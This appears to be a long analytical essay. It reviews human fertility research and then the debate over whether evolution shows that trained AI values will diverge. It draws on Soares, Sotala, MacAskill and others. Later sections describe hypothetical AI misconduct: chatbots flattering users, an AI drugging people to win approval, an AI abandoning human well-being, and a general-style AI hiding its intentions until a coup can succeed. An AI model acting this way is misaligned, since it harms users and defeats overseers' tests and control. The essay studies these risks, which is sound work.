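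Where food is plentiful, a stronger appetite no longer protects people from famine. Having no appetite would still be dangerous, so some appetite still helps people survive and reproduce. But a very strong appetite may now reduce the number of children people have, as Yudkowsky supposed when he connected chocolate with fewer dates and fewer children. Jokela, Elovainio and Kivimäki (2008) found some support for this in an American survey that followed young people into middle age. Those who were obese as young adults later had fewer children than those of normal weight, partly because fewer of them married. However, obesity is only a rough sign of appetite, since poverty and illness can affect both weight and marriage.

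Parental affection has lost much of its effect on children's survival. A baby nobody looks after will still die, but in rich countries nearly every child whose parents give ordinary care now grows up, so unusual devotion can hardly improve the odds. *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* explains that low child mortality allows researchers to use the number of births as a rough measure of reproductive success.

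Affection for children can still lead people to have more or fewer of them. Someone who loves looking after babies may want more, while someone devoted to the children they have may stop at two to give each a good education. Stopping early would raise fitness if better-educated children had more children of their own.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) looked for this effect in Sweden by following about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, over four generations. People who had fewer children had descendants with better education and incomes, especially if the family was well off to begin with. But they did not have more descendants, so having a small family did not increase their fitness. Kaplan and colleagues (1995) had already found no fitness benefit from small families among men in New Mexico, whose number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with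 their number of children.

Love for a partner has probably kept more of its effect on reproduction. Kohler and Rodgers note that the number of fertile years people spend in stable unions strongly influences how many children they have. Someone who falls in love easily and stays in love should spend more years in such a union, although couples can now stay together happily without having children.

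### Status, mating and births

Researchers have studied status more thoroughly than any other of these drives, and it shows most clearly how one step in a chain can fail. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They counted physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as status. The overall correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was 0.19. This effect is real but modest, and accounts for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. Among other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80.

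Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested whether men's status was less strongly linked to reproduction among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian, than among farmers. They found no significant difference, with a correlation of 0.18 in both groups. The correlation varied more with which part of reproduction a study measured and whether men could have several wives.

| Correlation of men's status with | Societies with polygyny | Societies without polygyny |
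|---|---|---|
| Surviving offspring | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Lower mortality of offspring | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| The wife's youth or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

High-status men gained mostly by fathering more children, and much less by keeping more of them alive. All these figures concern the status men had, not how much they wanted it. A drive for status would have raised reproduction only to the extent that men who wanted status more also got more of it.

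Von Rueden and Jaeggi left industrial societies out of their analysis to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. Vining (1986) had reviewed birth figures from those societies and found that people with more wealth and education tended to have fewer children. He called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". He argued that if people evolved to seek status because it brought descendants, the most successful people should have the largest families.

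Later work finds that this pattern differs by sex. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* reports that in Western populations educated women almost always have fewer children than other women, while educated men often have more children than other men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which richer men in industrial societies have somewhat more children, largely because poor men are more often childless. The link between status and births may therefore have weakened for men but not disappeared.

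Pérusse (1993) found that the link between status and reproduction weakened at the step from having sex to having children. He asked men in Quebec about their income, education and occupation, and about their sexual partners and how often they had sex with each. From the answers about sex, he estimated how many conceptions each man would probably have caused if nobody had used contraception. Status did not predict how many children the men actually had, but it strongly predicted the number of potential conceptions, accounting for up to 62% of the variation.

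The effect of status on births is roughly the product of two slopes:

$$\beta_{\text{births on status}} \approx \beta_{\text{mating on status}} \times \beta_{\text{births on mating}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man one standard deviation above average in status has 20% more sex than average, and that without contraception every 10% more sex brings 5% more births. He then has 10% more children than average. If contraception reduces the effect of sex on births to zero, he has only the average number of children, though his status still brings him as much sex as before. An investigator who had only the birth records might conclude that men no longer cared about status or that women no longer cared about it in men. Pérusse's data on sex make both conclusions unlikely, because higher-status men still had more sex. The link between status and births broke at a later step, between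 sex and conception.

Pérusse blamed monogamy as well as contraception, because a man with one wife can have only as many legitimate children as she does. His measure depends on men's own accounts of their sex lives, which successful men may exaggerate, and it does not directly show how much they wanted status or sex. Even so, his study is one of the few to measure both men's sex lives and their number of children, and it found that the drives persisted but no longer led to more children in the same men.

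### Infanticide and the case that the break is overstated

Sotala denies that contraception broke the link between human drives and reproduction, and cites infanticide as part of his evidence. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* he quotes figures from a book on the anthropology of childhood. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children because parents on the move could not carry and protect more. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed each family three children. Two anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women often had several brief affairs before a lasting marriage, and 54 of those births (38%) ended in infanticide.

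On this view, people have always weighed having children against other things they value, such as their own safety, and how many children they wanted has depended on circumstances. Sotala adds the economist Robin Hanson's idea that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. Farmers wanted many children because children could work, and they developed taboos against infanticide. Foragers found children a burden for longer and had fewer. If modern people resemble foragers in this respect, their evolved motives would have led to small families all along. Sotala also cites a survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

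Forager birth rates do not fit this claim well. Bentley, Goldberg and Jasieńska (1993) compared 57 societies without modern contraception and found that foragers averaged 5.6 births per woman, against 6.6 among intensive farmers. Gurven and Kaplan (2007) calculated that about 57% of children in hunter-gatherer societies lived to 15. Together these figures give a forager woman about 3.2 children who survived to 15. The Ache had more births than most foragers. Hill and Hurtado (1996) estimated about eight per woman when the Ache still lived in the forest, so even after losing a fifth of their children to infanticide, they would have had more than six left to raise.

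Populations of the distant past cannot have grown that fast for long, so women must have averaged close to two surviving children each. That is still well above the average in Japan or South Korea today. Hanson's idea explains why modern families would be smaller than farmers', but not why they would be so much smaller than foragers'. It also doesn't fit the pattern of who has reduced births most. Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest recent falls in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, who have gained the least wealth.

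Infanticide did not necessarily lower fitness either. Suppose a mother has a two-year-old and a newborn. Each has a 40% chance of surviving if she tries to carry both, but the older child has an 85% chance if she abandons the newborn. She would average 0.8 surviving children by keeping both and 0.85 by abandoning the newborn. These numbers are invented, but Sotala's anthropological sources cite scarcity and the burden of carrying small children as reasons for infanticide. Goodman and colleagues showed that a Swedish couple who stopped at one child in 1950 gained no comparable reproductive benefit.

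One reader of Sotala's essay made a similar objection, betting that even foragers had enough children to replace themselves. The reader agreed that people still have the drives selection gave them, and said the argument from evolution depends on people keeping those drives while the effects change. Sotala accepted that people still act on evolved motives whose effects on fitness are now very different, but he rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from what selection favoured. He thought below-replacement birth rates mattered less than the fact that most people still want children, and he doubted that birth rates had been falling long enough to tell whether the decline would last.

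His limited point about infanticide is correct, but most of his argument supports the view that human drives have persisted. If people weigh children against other goods as they always did, and many populations now fail to replace themselves as a result, then the same motives now affect reproduction differently.

### Twins and the inheritance of family size

When the drives' effect on reproduction changes, so do the traits that selection favors. If people differ genetically in how they respond to contraception and careers, the genes behind responses that lead to more children will become more common. Some biologists and economists expect this to raise birth rates again.

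Most of the evidence that family size is heritable comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation in family size is 0.35 between identical twins and 0.20 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.30, and the remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation would come from growing up together. The method assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect how many children they have.

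Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, applied this kind of analysis to Danish twins. Genes accounted for about 30–50% of the variation in family size among women born between 1880 and 1890 and women born after 1955, but much less among women born before or between those periods. Among men, the genetic effect was generally smaller and the effect of a shared upbringing larger.

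The same genes can matter more in one decade than another because heritability is the share of differences in a particular population that is due to genes, and circumstances can bring out those genes' effects or hide them. A stronger wish for children made little difference to the number a married woman had when nearly all had as many as their bodies allowed, but it made a large difference once couples could choose. Kohler and colleagues similarly found the largest genetic effects where people deliberately controlled births and had fairly equal opportunities, and they suggest that genes act mainly on the motivation to have children. The ages at which twins first tried for a child fitted that interpretation.

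Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, add that the loss of genetic variation Symons described would have kept the heritability of fertility low in the past. A new environment can link reproduction to traits that selection had not previously acted on, and these traits still have plenty of genetic variation. They report that most heritability estimates for modern populations fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

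### Selection that researchers have measured

Researchers can check more directly using DNA. They add up many genetic variants that are each slightly more common in people with some trait, such as long schooling, and see whether people with a high total have more or fewer children.

Beauchamp (2016) studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Those whose genes inclined them to more education had fewer children, at a rate that would lower average schooling by about one and a half months per generation. Kong and colleagues (2017) tracked a similar genetic score for education in nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or one standard deviation per 1,000 years at that pace. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so Kong and colleagues thought the full influence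 might be falling two or three times as fast. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, even after the researchers adjusted for years of education.

These changes are tiny compared with the several years of schooling that people gained over the same period. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* proposes an economic explanation for their direction. Someone who can earn more can afford more children, but also gives up more pay by staying at home with them. If the lost pay matters more, selection will act against genetic variants that raise earning power.

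The direction of selection also varies within a single country. Meitern and Hõrak cite work on British volunteers in which selection on many genetic scores was strongest among people with low incomes, little education or many sexual partners, and was reversed among people who became parents late.

Mathieson and colleagues (2023) studied births instead of education. In data on 785,604 people of European ancestry, they found 43 regions of the genome associated with childlessness or number of children. Many of these regions affect the body, for example the timing of puberty and menopause, levels of sex hormones, or endometriosis, a painful condition that can cause infertility. One region contains genes involved in processing fats from food. Selection has acted on a variant in this region for thousands of years, and it is still associated with having more children.

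So selection continues in modern populations, and at least one old link between a gene and reproduction persists. None of this work measured selection on hunger, sexual desire or affection. A variant might lower the number of children people have by weakening their wish for a family, or equally by making them better at exams.

### Whether births will recover

Collins and Page used heritability to forecast the world's population. The UN's model at the time assumed that a country's birth rate, once it had fallen, would fluctuate around a long-term level. They replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation and treated family size itself as the trait. If $f$ is the average number of children per woman and $\theta$ is the average size of the family in which a child grows up, the change per generation is

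$$\Delta f = h^2(\theta - f)$$

The average family size counted per child, $\theta$, is larger than the average number of children per woman, $f$, because larger families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, $f$ is 2. One of the four children belongs to a family of one and the other three belong to a family of three, so $\theta$ is $(1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5$.

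Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. In that distribution, $\theta$ is always one more than $f$. With their heritability of 0.3, births therefore rise by 0.3 per woman in every generation, whatever the starting level. Their median projection for the end of the century was a world fertility rate of 2.21, against 1.82 in the UN's model, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. In Europe, the projected rate rose to 2.46.

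The Institute for Family Studies, in *Will evolution undo the demographic transition*, criticised the assumption about family sizes, which considerably affects the result. If 20% of women have no children, 20% have one, 40% have two, 15% have three and 5% have four, the average is 1.65 and $\theta$ exceeds it by only 0.74. Births per woman would then rise by 0.22 per generation.

Both rates are slow compared with recent cultural change. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in about ten years, a larger change than the rise Collins and Page expect from selection in thirty. Their model also implies that births should have risen steadily in countries that have completed the shift to small families, but Arenberg and colleagues point out that this hasn't happened over the past half century. In the European Union, the fertility rate has stayed between 1.34 and 1.57 for twenty years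 and is now at the bottom of that range.

Fertility recovered for a time in some countries. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, identified 55 countries and territories where the fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen below 1.5 again. Many of the increases around 2000 came from women having children they had postponed, rather than from genetic change.

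Collins and Page acknowledged that further cultural change could delay or slow the recovery. They cited a model by Kolk and colleagues (2014) in which a new way of life with few children spreads quickly and births fall, then the descendants of people who resist it gradually bring births up again. If new ways of life keep appearing, births can stay low indefinitely. Collins and Page thought people might already be adapting to modern life in general, so that each new change would have less effect than the last.

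Arenberg and colleagues showed that births can stay low even without such novelties, because children do not always take after their parents. In their example, women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average and women of a low-fertility type have 0.33. A high-type mother's daughter has an 80% chance of being high type, and a low-type mother's daughter has a 75% chance of being low type. The population eventually settles at about three quarters high type but still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than before. Arenberg and colleagues found falling births in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement.

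Not everyone expects such groups to dwindle. Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) describes a model by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa of how parents pass on religion and other traditions. In their simulations, communities that have many children and keep most of them make up a growing share of the population, until the total population grows again. A comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argues that anyone who expects a permanent decline has to explain how culture can keep cancelling a genetic effect that accumulates in every generation.

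The evidence suggests that fertility will probably stay low over the next few generations, because culture has changed faster than natural selection can and has mostly changed in favour of smaller families. Whether fertility stays low over many centuries depends on whether culture keeps changing in that direction, which no one can determine from existing data.

Birth rates could return to replacement while sexual desire stayed almost unrelated to how many children people have. According to another comment on Hanson's blog, enjoying sex was once enough to ensure that people had children. Where people use effective contraception, someone with twice the usual desire for sex need not have more children, but someone who badly wants a third child can usually try for one. Selection would then act more on the wish for children than on the desire for sex.

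## Comparing fitness to the training objective of an AI

The argument from evolution compares the evolution of a species with the training of an AI system. The full comparison has four pairs.

| Human case | AI case |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training |
| Inclusive fitness | The outer objective |
| Drives such as hunger and sexual desire | Trained values |
| Farming, cities and contraception | Distribution shift after training |

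If this analogy is right, the persistence of human drives is bad news for AI training. A taste for sugar that persists after sugar becomes harmful can keep reducing fitness for many generations. An AI might similarly learn to seek approval because users approved of good help during training. It would then flatter users if it kept that value in situations where flattery wins more approval than help does.

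Comparing fitness to a training objective leaves out the developers' intended goal. An AI can go wrong because the training objective rewards something its developers don't want, or because its trained values differ from that objective. Natural selection has no intended goal, so the human case is evidence only about how values can differ from the measure that shaped them, not about how often developers will choose a bad measure.

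### Whether people try to maximise their fitness

Soares found that people kept disputing his statement that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness. In 2022 he separated it from two other claims that he thought they were confusing with it. He meant only that people have other aims and regularly give up some fitness for them, which he hoped was uncontroversial. The first of the other claims is stronger: if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The second, which Soares also believes but put off arguing for, is that an AI would not leave humanity a fair share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation.

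Soares supported the modest claim with a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves fitness in the same ways, such as by making the person settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module works by reasoning and takes account of longer-term effects than the enjoyment did. If enjoying art helps to attract partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for the loss. A fitness maximiser would accept. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that people who feel reluctant are worried about having fewer descendants. In a harsher version, someone kills the person and uses the same atoms to build something that only spreads the person's genes. For a fitness maximiser, this would be close to the best possible offer.

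*Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, an essay its author later withdrew, objects that the first offer sounds repellent mainly because it involves brain surgery by a stranger. It proposes another offer, in which a genie has found someone's perfect mate, but the mate will die if ever exposed to fine art. The essay predicts that the vast majority of single people would want to meet this mate, which would show that they don't care very much about art. That may be so, but a perfect mate satisfies drives such as love and sexual desire, so someone could accept the genie's offer without wanting any descendants.

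Parenthood seems a better candidate for a motive aimed at fitness, but love for one's own baby arrives with the baby, as we would expect of a drive with its own trigger. One parent described coming to feel, during a first pregnancy, like part of an organism that spans generations, and took this as a sign of optimising for fitness. A reply under *Some humans are fitness maximizers* points out that a true maximiser would have cared about her cousins in the same way before she was pregnant, roughly an eighth as much, and about their children a sixteenth as much. Few people care about their relatives in this way.

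Actual behaviour is better evidence than responses to imagined offers, and it too seems to support Soares. A few sperm donors have had hundreds of children, yet sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas men who wanted to maximise their fitness would pay the banks. Donating offers less opportunity than this suggests, because according to one reader who checked, banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and customers then pass over many of those accepted. But men who wanted to maximise their fitness would still apply, and most men never do.

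### From loving children to diverging values

People who accept that humans don't maximise fitness often add that they love their children, which seems close enough. Soares responded by asking whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children could move their minds into silicon and live without genomes. He thinks most parents would go on loving their children. Love for children and concern for genes went together in the past only because children always had genes.

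*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post that attacks the whole comparison, disputes the biology behind the example of the silicon children. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and the post argues that natural selection works on units of heredity. Copying their DNA a few extra times in every cell would take animals almost no resources, but it would not make them fitter. Human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Fitness depends on whether new individuals inherit the traits. On this view, as on the broader of the two descriptions of selection that Byrnes compared, silicon children who took after their parents would be a reproductive success. The objection therefore weakens this example, but not the one about sight.

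Soares concluded from the example of the children that the best option by one standard is often extreme, and that standards which rate ordinary options similarly can rate extreme ones very differently. Any mismatch between an AI's aims and human values is therefore likely to grow once the AI leaves training and optimises strongly.

A growing mismatch need not be a disaster, however. Suppose that how much an AI values each option has a correlation of 0.9 with how much people value it, and that both follow a bell curve. If the AI picks its favourite of ten options, people can expect an outcome 1.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.5 for the option they would like best. If it picks its favourite of a million, they can expect 4.4 instead of 4.9. The shortfall more than triples, but people are far better off than when the AI chose from ten options.

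Problems arise when resources are limited and a new option serves one set of values but not the other. For example, an AI might have 100 units of resources and care equally about human well-being and something else, called squiggles. At first, its only option is a process that turns each unit of resources into one unit of well-being and one squiggle. Then it discovers a process that turns each unit into three squiggles and no well-being. If it simply adds up the two goods, it will put everything into the new process, which yields a total of three per unit of resources instead of two. Human well-being falls from 100 to 0, even though the AI still values well-being and squiggles equally.

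The result is different if the AI cares less about each additional unit of something it already has in plenty. Let it add the square roots of the two totals instead, and let $s$ be the share of resources that it keeps in the old process:

$$U = \sqrt{300 - 200s} + \sqrt{100s}$$

The first square root is for squiggles and the second for well-being. $U$ is highest at $s = 1/2$, so human well-being falls to 50, which is a serious but not total loss.

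One reader of Soares's essay thought that its reasoning proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself who also valued coffee at 40 dollars a month, and doubted that the two would become enemies as soon as either began to optimise seriously. They needn't, because a mild taste that is soon satisfied uses few resources, as in the square-root case. Many human drives, such as hunger, fade once satisfied, so people haven't used new technology to turn everything they own into sweet food. Soares's reasoning holds for an AI with a value that is never satisfied and competes with human needs. We can't tell from the human case whether training tends to produce such values.

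His example also depends on what people correspond to in the comparison. When the imagined children move into silicon, they lose nothing, but their genes disappear. Soares compares people to the genes, whereas Sotala compares them to the children, because he thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting humans to care about their offspring than like optimising them for fitness. If an AI did come to care about people in that way, it could keep doing so after much else had changed. Whether training can bring that about is disputed, and parents' love for their children shows only that selection produced something similar once.

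### Old drives and new behaviour

One critic of Sotala agreed that humans have kept their old drives, but replied that the argument from evolution does not depend on new ones. An old drive can lead to very different behavior when people's options change.

According to this critic, drives vary in how closely they specify behaviour. The goal of breathing or blinking is hardly distinct from the act, whereas curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost nothing, so each person has to work out what to do. The critic's example was the eradication of disease. For nearly all of history nobody could contribute to it, and many people thought disease was a punishment from the gods. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people learned to manufacture microscopic things in bulk, set up international bodies and wiped out smallpox. An observer might have concluded that humans had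 suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases, but they were acting on motives they had long had.

Sotala agreed that behaviour can change this much, but asked whether such a change would be a "sharp left turn". People in the distant past could easily have followed a story about magicians who rid the world of a disease, and might have cheered. Modern readers likewise understand what moves the characters in Homer and *Gilgamesh*. Sotala admitted that a tribal warrior might find office life disgusting. But he thought the warrior's ideals were learned strategies for winning love, respect and power, and that the warrior could learn new ones if he saw that they worked. Sotala expected people to be generally happy with the result if an AI extended its values to new situations in this way.

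The smallpox example supports part of each position. Nobody could have predicted what curiosity and altruism would lead to by listing what foragers did about illness, which is a reason not to rely on an AI's record in training. But the new acts still helped people, as altruism always had, since fewer people died. Contraception is the opposite case, a new way to satisfy a drive without producing its old result. An abstract drive can lead to either kind of behavior, so knowing that an AI's drive is abstract does not tell us which to expect.

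### Sotala's weak and strong versions

During this exchange Sotala concluded that people were using one name for two arguments. He accepts the weak version, that an AI's values may lead to different behaviour once its abilities or surroundings change, by an amount nobody can yet estimate. He rejects the strong version, that the human record shows an AI will by default go catastrophically wrong. He said he had written against the strong version because he found it in passages by Soares and Yudkowsky, whether or not they had intended it.

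He argued that the strong version needs an extra assumption, that evolution consistently optimised humans for a single thing. If selection favoured different traits at different times, modern behaviour could reflect that mixture, and humans would have had no original target to depart from. He contrasted evolution with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Its opponents and tactics changed as it trained, but it was always rewarded for winning. Developers can hold an AI to one goal from the start, so he would expect it to stay closer to that goal than humans stayed to fitness.

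The critic thought the weak version was the whole argument and was sufficient, because it does not matter whether evolution had one objective or many, as long as selection or training can produce abstract drives. The critic also doubted that AlphaGo wants to win in any abstract sense, and suspected that it has many separate drives for different situations in Go. Sotala agreed, but said training would still have shaped all of them toward winning.

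The weak version is enough to show that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour later, and so that developers have a problem to solve, but it is not enough to give a probability of disaster. The history of human drives fits the weak version well, because the drives' links to reproduction changed by such different amounts. With only this record to go on, someone predicting how far a new system's behaviour would depart from its training could say little more than the weak version's "unknown amount".

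### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its fourth chapter, listed in the book's online resources as "You Don't Get What You Train For", makes the comparison with evolution.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how the chapter extends Yudkowsky's example of the taste for sugar to sucralose, a sweetener that supplies no energy. Selection gave people the taste rather than a desire for energy, and they invented sucralose once they had more control over their surroundings. In the chapter's analogy, developers likewise cannot directly give an AI a wish to help people, so they train it on outward signs, such as whether people express approval. A more powerful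 AI might find that it could get more of these signs by drugging people, or it might have acquired a stranger preference that differs from human flourishing as much as sucralose differs from sugar.

Sucralose is a good example of a drive that persisted, because people still enjoy sweetness without getting the calories that the drive evolved to secure. But it doesn't show that the drive now harms fitness by leading people to have fewer children. People often choose sweeteners because they already eat too much and want to be healthier, and someone with plenty of food loses nothing by eating something without calories.

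The supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels to illustrate Yudkowsky's earlier point that drives came before planning. Squirrels hide nuts because they want to hide nuts. A squirrel that hid them as part of a plan to pass on its genes might do better, since a few studies have found that squirrels leave more than 70% of the nuts they bury unrecovered. But natural selection could produce the instinct far more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains a neural network, also keeps whatever improves the score most easily. They think this is probably part of why chatbots flatter users. Training often rewarded flattery, and chatbots developed an impulse to flatter that persists even when a user is close to psychosis.

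This example fits the comparison with fitness less well than it seems to. If raters rewarded flattery, a chatbot that flatters is doing what the outer objective rewarded, and the fault is that this objective differed from what the developers intended. Humans, by contrast, did not come to pursue the measure that shaped them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the data as ambiguous between "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". That ambiguity is a real problem for AI training, but fitness involves no such difference between what someone wanted and what someone measured.

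In the supplement *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for the claim about cooperation that Soares had put off. They suggest that people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe because human ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as models. On this account, the person doing the modelling came to feel some of what the other person felt, and kindness partly grew out of that. An AI lacks a human body and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself and cannot use the same shortcut. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *More Was Possible*, counters that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have misbehaved their motives have not been especially alien. Imitating human writing differs from growing up with a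 primate's brain, but it makes such a brain less necessary for humanlike motives than the supplement implies.

### MacAskill's differences and Gillen's reply

The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book, thought the comparison with evolution acceptable for one purpose, explaining to a layperson that training a system for a behaviour does not automatically produce that behaviour in new conditions. He thought it a bad guide to how hard the problem is. His basic reason was that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that maximise fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be trying to produce systems that behave well in them.

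He added that developers can do several things evolution could not. They can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape a single mind in fine detail throughout its training, instead of choosing among minds that grew from random genomes. They have some tools for looking inside the system. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly favored.

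Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the purpose of the comparison. On Gillen's reading, it supports one premise, that the relation between a training environment and the preferences it produces is complicated and poorly understood. This premise concerns a single training run, before anyone inspects the result and makes changes. The book's other premises are that the resulting complications are hard to spot and correct, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected at length, corrected itself or built other AIs. Its drastic conclusion depends on all of these premises. MacAskill's list describes the whole development process, so Gillen considers it relevant to whether complications can be spotted and corrected, but not to the premise about a single run.

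A commenter replied that the book never separates a training run from the process around it, and that very few readers would interpret the argument as Gillen did. The commenter seems right about the readers, but Gillen's version is easier to assess because it makes clear how little the analogy to evolution needs to establish. Nobody was inspecting early humans for unwanted drives or trying to correct them, so their history is no evidence about whether inspection and correction would work. If Gillen is right, most of the case for disaster depends on premises that need support from something other than evolution.

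Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepted something close to this. His *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the argument without evolution. He argues that optimising a system for success tends to fill it with many internal forces that happen to balance in a way that produces success in training, and that current AI systems show signs of such forces. Developers' corrections seem to hide the forces without removing them, so a system that behaves well in English may misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese. He wrote that evolution is one useful way to see the point and was historically important in getting researchers to notice it.

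Bensinger also disputed how much testing can show. Suppose a ruler gives a general only one new soldier a day, to be sure he never becomes dangerous. Testing the general's loyalty while a coup is impossible doesn't reliably show what he would do once a coup could succeed. The same problem affects tests of an AI that cannot yet overpower anyone. A reader of Gillen's post added that no one could convincingly test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the person wouldn't believe the test was real.

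In a comment on Bensinger's reply, MacAskill said that none of this showed disaster to be overwhelmingly likely. He has put the risk at 1–10%, which he considers enormously important. Bensinger says that current work is insufficient, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that further work, including work done with AI's help, would also be insufficient. The example of the general is a good reason not to treat passed tests as proof. But the ruler still learns something from the tests, and he would learn more if he could partly read the general's mind.

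### Breeding instead of natural selection

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also thinks natural selection is a fairly weak comparison, and he prefers animal breeding because developers can shape training deliberately. If people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect them to be so across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only at a level of ability far beyond that range.

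A member of MIRI's staff used the colour of tigers to illustrate that selection leaves some traits free to vary. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but they could still be bright orange because deer are bad at telling orange from green. Similarly, breeders selected bulldogs and pugs for their looks and unintentionally gave them breathing problems. AI developers can select only for what they know how to measure, and an AI can vary in many more ways than a dog can.

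Another participant objected that being free to vary does not mean varying at random. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, so someone who expects trouble has to explain why the simplest pattern would be a bad one, not just point out that countless strange patterns would also fit. Developers can also supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which dog breeders cannot do. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about these disputes, a character called Simplicia similarly objects that people train systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for.

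Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because someone chooses the target and can change it when the results disappoint. It is a less useful comparison for what happens after training, because bred animals mostly remain under human control. They therefore offer little evidence about how a successfully bred animal would behave with far greater powers and options.

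### Genomes and brains

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a more basic difficulty with the comparison. AI training produces the system that people will use, whereas evolution produces a genome, from which each brain must develop and then learn. To make people want fitness, selection would have needed a genome that reliably gave adults one highly abstract goal whatever their upbringing, which the post considers impossible. Some human brains may still contain such a goal, and a process that adjusted brains directly might be able to produce more of them.

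If so, the failure of selection to give people that goal is very weak evidence that AI training will fail. The fair comparison would be with developers who chose only a network's layout and a few settings for how it learns, then hoped it would develop the right values, but nobody builds AI that way. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* bases a related objection on the fact that most of what each brain learned was lost at death.

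A defender of the comparison replied to this kind of objection that gradient descent does not adjust an AI's values directly either, because the network has no separate "values" component to adjust. It makes whatever small changes improve the score, so it may make as much of a mess as evolution did. That is a fair warning against assuming that developers can simply write in a goal, but it does not restore the comparison. Gradient descent still changes the network that does the thinking, and can keep changing it in response to what the network does, whereas genes have to work through development and experience.

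The post also makes weaker claims. Like Cannell in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, it counts the large human population as a success. It suggests that people with a stronger urge to reproduce might never have built the industrial civilisation that made that population possible. One commenter found this impossible to define, let alone measure.

The post concedes the weakest form of the argument, that a process which selects by some criterion can produce a being that does not aim to satisfy it. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* goes slightly further, agreeing that both natural selection and gradient descent can instil values that are useful for a time and later turn out to be misaligned, but it argues that the details of each process limit which values it can produce. For example, there were technical reasons for genes to influence people's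 values through reward circuits in the brain, and the essay finds no similar reason for a neural network to end up with such circuits. If that is correct, human drives are partly a component of the machinery that trains a person, and comparing them only with the values an AI has after training is misleading.

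## Comparing human drives to the targets and rewards of AI training

If drives are part of what trains a person, the right counterpart to an AI's outer objective may be something other than fitness. Kaj Sotala proposes the traits that selection favoured, such as care for offspring. Quintin Pope proposes the reward circuitry that shapes each person's goals during life. Both see less reason for alarm in human history than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but for different reasons.

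### The traits that selection favoured

Sotala gave *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* the alternative title "Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties." He argues that selection favoured caring about one's children and, in some circumstances, sexual jealousy, and that people still feel both. He likens AI training to this selection, so he would expect an AI trained to care about human values to keep caring about them as its abilities grow.

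Sotala thinks an AI might keep its values better than people have kept theirs. Natural selection gave people many desires, and a couple who decide against children are often acting on a desire other than the one for children. An AI that developers had trained to care only about human well-being would have no competing desires. However, he is cautious about reasoning by analogy and thinks there are more direct reasons to worry about AI.

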